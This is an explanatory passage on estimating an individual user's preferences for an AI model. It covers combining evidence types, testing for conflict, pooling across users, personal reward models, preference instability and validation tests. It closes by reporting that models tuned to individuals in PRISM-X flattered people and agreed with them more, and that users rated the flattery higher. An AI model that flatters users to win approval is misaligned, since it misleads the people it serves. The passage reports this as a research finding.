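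On a range of simulated tasks, Baur and colleagues found that learning from several kinds of evidence together gave better results than learning from any one of them, and that the resulting behaviour held up better when the environment changed. Their approach also has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to decide by hand how much each kind of evidence should count. But evidence with a larger β has more influence, so a developer who sets every β to 1 is still deciding this indirectly, without noticing it.

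### Testing whether the evidence conflicts

All these methods assume that everything the person does reflects one reward function. Economists who combine survey choices with real purchases make the same assumption, and they can test it. In 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa estimated travel preferences from survey answers and actual journeys together, allowing the errors in the two kinds of data to differ in size. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out a test for whether two sets of choices differ only in the size of their errors. The analyst first checks whether one set of weights fits both sets of choices when each has its own β. Testing whether β is also the same is worthwhile only if one set of weights fits both.

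Suppose an analyst estimates the email user's weights from comparisons alone, assuming β = 1, and gets 2.0 for warmth and −1.0 for each hundred words. From the user's own emails, the analyst gets 0.5 and −0.25. Both sets of weights imply that warmth is worth two hundred extra words. They differ only in scale, because the user is four times as consistent when choosing as when writing, so the analyst can combine the evidence.

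Now suppose the emails had given 0.5 and +0.4. No positive β can turn a dislike of length into a liking for it, so the two estimates conflict unless the difference is due to chance. To check, the analyst fits the data with separate weights and then with shared ones, and usually measures the difference in fit as twice the drop in log-likelihood. Here, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. If there are enough comparisons to make their weights certain, 17 emails with these estimates give a value of about 1.4, which is no evidence of conflict. With 400 emails, the value would be about 33, which leaves no real doubt that the estimates conflict.

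An analyst who skips this test may never notice the conflict. The shared fit would set β for the emails at about an eighth of its value for the comparisons, which treats the user's writing as almost random. The emails would then hardly affect the combined estimate, which would still look sensible.

Averaging the weights would be worse. It gives 1.25 for warmth and −0.3 for length, which implies that the user would accept more than four hundred extra words for a warm email, and neither the comparisons nor the emails support that.

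One possible explanation is that the analyst has the wrong choice set, as with the user who couldn't write short, warm emails. If the weights inferred from the emails were right, about a quarter of the emails would be short and warm. If hardly any are, the comparisons are probably the better guide.

The analyst should also look for a bias that could explain the direction of the conflict. Seeing two drafts side by side could explain it here, and the assistant can test this by showing one draft at a time. The effort of typing can't, since it would make the user's own emails shorter. Both estimates may also be right. The user may write the difficult emails, which need more explanation, and leave the routine ones to the assistant. In that case the model needs another feature, such as how complicated the subject is.

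Often the quickest way to find out is to ask. The assistant could say, "The emails you write are longer than the drafts you pick. Which length would you like from me?" The user might reply that they never have time to cut their own emails down, which would settle the matter. If the assistant doesn't ask, it has to resolve the conflict itself, and Ellis and Huang's experiment showed that different systems do this differently.

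Agreement is some evidence that the shared weights are right, but it doesn't prove it. A user who wrongly believes that their manager finds short emails rude will write long emails and also pick long drafts. The demonstrations and comparisons will then agree, and the assistant will infer that the user likes long emails.

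## Estimating one person's values from few answers and testing the result

An assistant usually has little evidence about any one user, and noise makes that evidence go even less far. The email user picks the long warm draft over the short plain one 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. If the assistant estimates the log-odds from n answers, the standard error is about

1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

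where p is the probability of picking the warm draft. For 20 answers the standard error is 0.46, almost as large as the preference itself. If the assistant asked 20 times, there would be a 9 per cent chance that the plain draft got more clicks than the warm one, and another 9 per cent chance of a tie.

The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to show which draft the user prefers at the usual 95 per cent level. If the estimate were exactly 0.5, this would take about 66 answers. But the estimate will be lower than that about half the time, so an analyst who wants an 80 per cent chance of reaching that level needs about 134. Larger preferences take far fewer answers to detect. The short warm and short plain drafts differ by a full point, and about 20 answers would be enough for an estimate of that size.

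### Borrowing from other people

Other users' answers can give the assistant a reasonable first guess at a person's values. In a mixed logit model, each person has their own weights, drawn from a population distribution that is often normal. Given a person's weights, their choices follow the ordinary logit. The analyst estimates the average and spread of the weights from everyone's choices, then applies Bayes' rule to one person's answers to find which weights are likely for them. Hierarchical Bayes also treats the average and spread as uncertain, and includes that uncertainty in the estimate of the person's weights.

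To learn how much people differ, the analyst needs more than one answer from each of them. Suppose 62 per cent of all votes favour the warm draft. If every user picks it 62 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of users will give the same answer twice, but if each user has a fixed favourite, all of them will give the same answer twice.

Now suppose the log-odds for this pair of drafts vary across people with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 20 answers, the weight on the user's own data is

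spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.21) = 0.54

and the other 0.46 goes to the population average. If the average user is nearly indifferent, with log-odds of 0.1, and this user's answers give 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.1, or 0.32. The assistant would then expect the user to pick the warm draft 58 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of the assistant's uncertainty falls from 0.46 to 0.34.

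In this example, knowing the population is worth about 17 answers from the user. Their own data would get a weight of 0.23 after 5 answers and 0.85 after 100. These weights depend on how much people differ. If the spread were only 0.1, the weight on 20 answers would be 0.04, because an unusual result would probably be due to chance. If the spread were 2, the weight would be 0.95.

### What borrowing does to unusual people

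Borrowing reduces the average error across people but increases it for anyone far from the average. Suppose the population's average log-odds are 0.5, again with a spread of 0.5, and one user has log-odds of −1.0, so they pick the plain draft 73 per cent of the time. After five answers, the assistant's estimate for this user will average about +0.2, so it will usually send warm emails to someone who prefers plain ones. The average estimate reaches zero after about ten answers. After 20 it is −0.24, which has the correct sign but is only a quarter of the true size.

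This happens partly because the normal distribution makes such a user very rare. Suppose instead that users fall into two groups, with 85 per cent at log-odds of +1 and 15 per cent at −1. If a new user picks the plain draft four times out of five, the probability that they belong to the smaller group is already 78 per cent. An analyst should therefore look at the shape of the variation between people as well as its size.

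A fully pooled model makes no adjustment for the individual. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent the other. A system that always gives the majority's favourite disappoints 49 per cent of people every time, while one that chooses between the responses in proportion to their support disappoints everyone about half the time.

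### Shared features and personal weights

AI researchers use other people's answers in much the same way, but they usually have to learn the features as well, because nobody can list everything that readers notice in a text. Barreto and colleagues train a language model to turn each response into a set of numbers, called reward features, and give each person their own weights on them. They learn the features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, using a simple logistic regression.

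They tested this on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from a new user, the method predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. But the simulated users never made mistakes, so each comparison could supply up to one bit of information. Thirty comparisons could therefore supply up to 30 bits, and a user's likes and dislikes amount to only 13. The email user's choice between two drafts that differed by a hundred words supplied 0.04 bits.

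Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for new users. This limit falls towards zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it levels off, however many answers each gives. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore ask many people a few questions each, since a small group may contain nobody like the next user.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to infer a set of numbers that describes a user, based on a few of their comparisons. Both the reward model and the model that writes the responses can then take these numbers as input. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations. The penalty pulls the estimate towards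 the average, as the 0.46 did for the email user.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with a pooled Bradley–Terry model. The paper's own method, VRF, also estimates the uncertainty in what it infers about each user, and learns less from comparisons where the reward is uncertain. The paper tests the methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes and on the real participants in PRISM.

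| Method | Simulated users | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| PAL (shared prototypes) | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe (shared reward functions, personal weights) | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

The other three personal methods did worse than the pooled model on the simulated users and scored within a point of it on PRISM. VRF did better than the pooled model on both, and its probabilities on PRISM were also more accurate. The average gap between its predicted and actual accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model.

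Some of VRF's advantage may come from its different training objective rather than from modelling individuals. When Lee and colleagues restored the ordinary objective and kept the rest of the method, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 per cent, below the pooled model's.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by giving each user a shared set of weights plus a personal deviation, then removing the deviation. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a large dataset of comparisons, with a median of 225 each. Their method was three percentage points more accurate than an off-the-shelf reward model, but removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On both this dataset and PRISM, the estimate fitted to a person predicted their choices no better than the estimate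 fitted to a randomly chosen other person. For new users, adding a personal part based on five comparisons reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

There was no gain even for people with more than 200 comparisons. The problem may be the features, which Eldagla and colleagues built from the internal representations of a reward model trained for people in general. Those representations may contain little information about what individuals disagree on. Barreto and colleagues got a similar result when they fitted personal weights to features learned without distinguishing between raters.

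Personal estimates look more useful when each person answers many questions about options with a few known features. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, and each person answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions. Models fitted to one person's answers made fewer errors than a model fitted to everyone's. But the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the personal models were a different kind of network, so personal data may not explain all of the difference.

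### Asking the same people two years later

The tests of personal reward models above used choices that real or simulated people had already made. In *PRISM-X*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues instead let people try models tuned to their own preferences. They re-recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same model tuned on everybody's PRISM ratings, a model tuned to the individual, and a model with a description of the person in its prompt.

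The individually tuned model placed ten learned vectors in front of each message. Each person's vectors were a mixture of components shared by all users, so this method also used other people's data.

Participants had conversations on four kinds of topic. For each one, they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and chose the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription.

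| Model | Chosen first | Rating, compared with the standard model | Payment, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning accounts for about two-thirds of the individually tuned model's lead over the standard model in first choices, and three-quarters of its lead in ratings. The remaining difference was borderline statistically significant for first choices, significant for ratings, and not significant for rankings after the conversation.

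This doesn't show that people want the same things. PRISM had only about six conversations per person. The pooled model may also have been partly personalized already, because it could learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. The poor result for prompts may not apply to stronger models, and much of it reflected shorter replies.

The study also compared ratings, hypothetical payments and behaviour as measures of preference. Ratings and hypothetical payments put the same model first 72 per cent of the time. The model a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their reported favourite only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, when chance would give 25 per cent. People may write more to a model because they like it, or because it misunderstood them.

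Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and how they had described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40.1 per cent of the time. When it held the conversations itself, it picked the favourite 32.3 per cent of the time and ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 per cent of the time. Yet the simulated users' average scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the real ones. So a developer could use simulated users to find out which model is most popular, but not to check whether an estimate of one person's values fits that person.

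### Tests for a personal estimate

An estimate can fit a person's past answers and still be wrong in several ways, each of which needs a different test.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Predict held-out choices better than a strong pooled model | The personal part adds nothing |
| Come close to the accuracy that the person's repeat answers allow | The model is missing something the person cares about |
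| Recover known weights from simulated answers | The method is unsuitable, or there are too few answers |
| Predict a different kind of evidence | The estimate depends on how the analyst asked |
| Predict choices in a new setting | The estimate relies on features that happened to go together |
| Get the person's agreement | The estimate describes habits or mistakes they reject |

The first test needs a good pooled model. A better pooled model helped Chen far more than personal data did, so a personal method can easily look useful when compared with a weak pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues' comparison with another person's estimate is a helpful second check, because if a stranger's weights work just as well, the improvement doesn't come from capturing the person's own values.

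The analyst should also hold out whole conversations instead of single clicks, because several clicks may concern the same drafts. Even then, a flaw in the data can affect both the training and test answers. Eldagla and colleagues found such a flaw in the published code for LoRe, which formatted the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could get about 98 per cent of held-out choices right by detecting the brackets. Its accuracy was about 59 per cent without them.

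A test on one person's choices is also very imprecise. With 20 held-out answers and an accuracy of around 62 per cent, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take more than 2,000 answers. Researchers can test a method by averaging over many people, but the method may make things worse for some users even if the average improves. An assistant can rarely prove from one user's held-out answers that its estimate for that user is better than the pooled estimate.

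### How often people repeat their answers

If a person wavers, that limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. The email user picks the long warm draft over the short plain one 62 per cent of the time, so the assistant can do no better than always predict "warm" and be right 62 per cent of the time. Two of the user's own answers agree less often, 53 per cent of the time.

Repeat answers therefore don't give the ceiling directly, but they do limit it. If a person gives the same answer twice with probability a, and the two answers are independent, the best possible accuracy lies between

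a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

For example, if they repeat 80 per cent of their answers, the ceiling is between 80 and 89 per cent. A model that scores 75 per cent may have little left to learn, and one that scores 98 per cent is probably using something like the brackets.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed which patient should get the kidney, and 10 to 18 per cent of the time when they disagreed with each other. Accidental clicks can't explain this, because the second study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back to the question less than 2 per cent of the time.

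Repeating a few questions makes people look more stable than they are. Someone who answered the same two-option question 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their more common answer 59 per cent of the time on average.

In their larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that people changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers, depending on the question. They also fitted a model to each session and checked whether each person's models agreed. For people who were unstable on both measures, one kind of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable on both. Its predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time after training on three of the four sessions tested.

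Some participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they thought, which would make their later answers better evidence, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

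In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings agreed on the best model 68.8 per cent of the time. They gave both in the same sitting, about the same conversations, so the figure shows how much the answer depends on the form of the question, not how stable it is from one week to the next.

### When there may be no preference to find

Some unstable answers may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person had no real opinion about the greeting. The ratings may instead have depended on the other responses shown with it, because PRISM participants saw up to four responses together.

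Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are on a scale of 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed in 18.6 per cent of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half.

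So inconsistency doesn't simply average out. But the verdicts weren't necessarily better without the inconsistent raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent but may not be paying attention. Removing inconsistent people can also remove a point of view, if people who see both sides of a question are less consistent about it.

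An assistant with a single user can't drop its least reliable rater, but it can give less weight to topics on which the user's answers are inconsistent. If the user has no settled view on how to sign off an email, the assistant can choose a sign-off without treating it as the user's preference. Consistency checks don't detect when the user and the assistant understand a word differently. A user who always takes "professional" to mean "brief" will pass every check, even though the assistant may think they want formality.

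### Recovering weights that are already known

Before trusting an estimate, the analyst can simulate a person with known weights, generate as many answers as the real person gave, and check whether the method recovers those weights. If it doesn't, a poor result for the real person may be due to the method or to having too few answers.

For example, Chen used a simulation to explain why weights from two halves of a person's PRISM conversations barely correlated. When the simulated people's tastes differed by the amount estimated from the whole dataset, the correlations were just as low, at no more than 0.04. Doubling these differences raised the correlations to at most 0.13. We should therefore expect a low correlation from six conversations per person, even if their tastes are stable.

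The whole dataset does suggest stable differences in how people weigh length. The average weight was 0.23 relative to the spread of each person's own ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. A pooled model would give these people longer responses, but six conversations are too few to identify them.

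Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in real data by altering the numerical representations of PRISM responses so that two groups of people wanted opposite things. Personal estimates then predicted 88 per cent of choices, compared with 57 per cent for a single shared estimate. Their method could therefore have found strong preferences of that form if there had been any in the unaltered data, but it could have missed preferences that were weaker or took another form. Even in an entirely simulated population, it matched only about half of the users to their own true preferences rather than somebody else's.

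### Other evidence, new settings and the person's agreement

If an estimate based on clicks describes what someone wants, it should also help to predict their edits, their ratings and what they say. For the email user, weights of 1.0 and −0.5 imply that they will shorten a long draft more readily than they will remove a friendly greeting. An analyst should choose the evidence for such a test carefully. For example, the low agreement between favourites and behaviour in PRISM-X may be due more to the message counts than to the favourites.

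Testing the estimate in new settings can show whether it depends on features that happened to go together. Suppose every draft in the user's comparisons was between 100 and 200 words long. A length weight of −0.5 could predict those choices well. But an assistant that maximised the estimated reward would send a warm ten-word email, which most people would find abrupt. The assistant could discover the problem by offering one 30-word draft. In PRISM-X, the new setting was a conversation about emotional well-being, a topic the original study had not included, and the tuned models kept their advantage there. But when Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared preferences learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, those preferences predicted choices less well than the off-the-shelf reward model did.

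Finally, the assistant can show the person its estimate. In PRISM-X, 92 per cent of participants agreed that the description of their ideal AI they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted, though nearly half changed it when given the chance. A broad description can easily stay accurate while more detailed preferences change. Someone who wants an AI to be "helpful and honest" will probably still want that in two years, even if they then prefer a different style of email.

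A stricter test would use a specific claim, such as "You would read 200 extra words to get a warmer email, but not 300." People may agree with any description that sounds reasonable, so the assistant could show each person two descriptions, one based on their own answers and one based on another user's. If they can't tell which is theirs, their agreement is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

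### Why predicting choices is not enough

An estimate can pass a choice-prediction test while getting the person's trade-offs wrong. Suppose the assistant estimates the email user's weights as 0.6 for warmth and −0.5 for length, when the true weight on warmth is 1.0. Both sets of weights put the four drafts in the same order, so they predict the same winner in every pair and are equally accurate. But under the estimated weights warmth is worth 120 extra words, while under the true weights it is worth 200. The analyst can tell them apart by offering a warm draft 160 words longer than a plain one. The true weights imply that the user will pick the warm draft 55 per cent of the time, and the estimated weights imply 45 per cent.

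Better-chosen questions can correct the trade-offs, but they can't show that the choices reflect the person's values. A model of the video user that predicts ninety minutes of scrolling every night would pass a held-out test and do well against a pooled model, and it might even predict the same behaviour in another app. The user would reject it only when asked whether they wanted to scroll for ninety minutes. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, too, the inferred rewards were worthless even though the predictions were accurate.

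PRISM-X found that the tuned models flattered people and agreed with them more than the standard model did, and that participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery, even after controlling for length. An estimate of a person's values that included a taste for flattery would predict those ratings better. Whether the assistant should act on that taste depends on whether the person would still want the flattery if they knew it was flattery.
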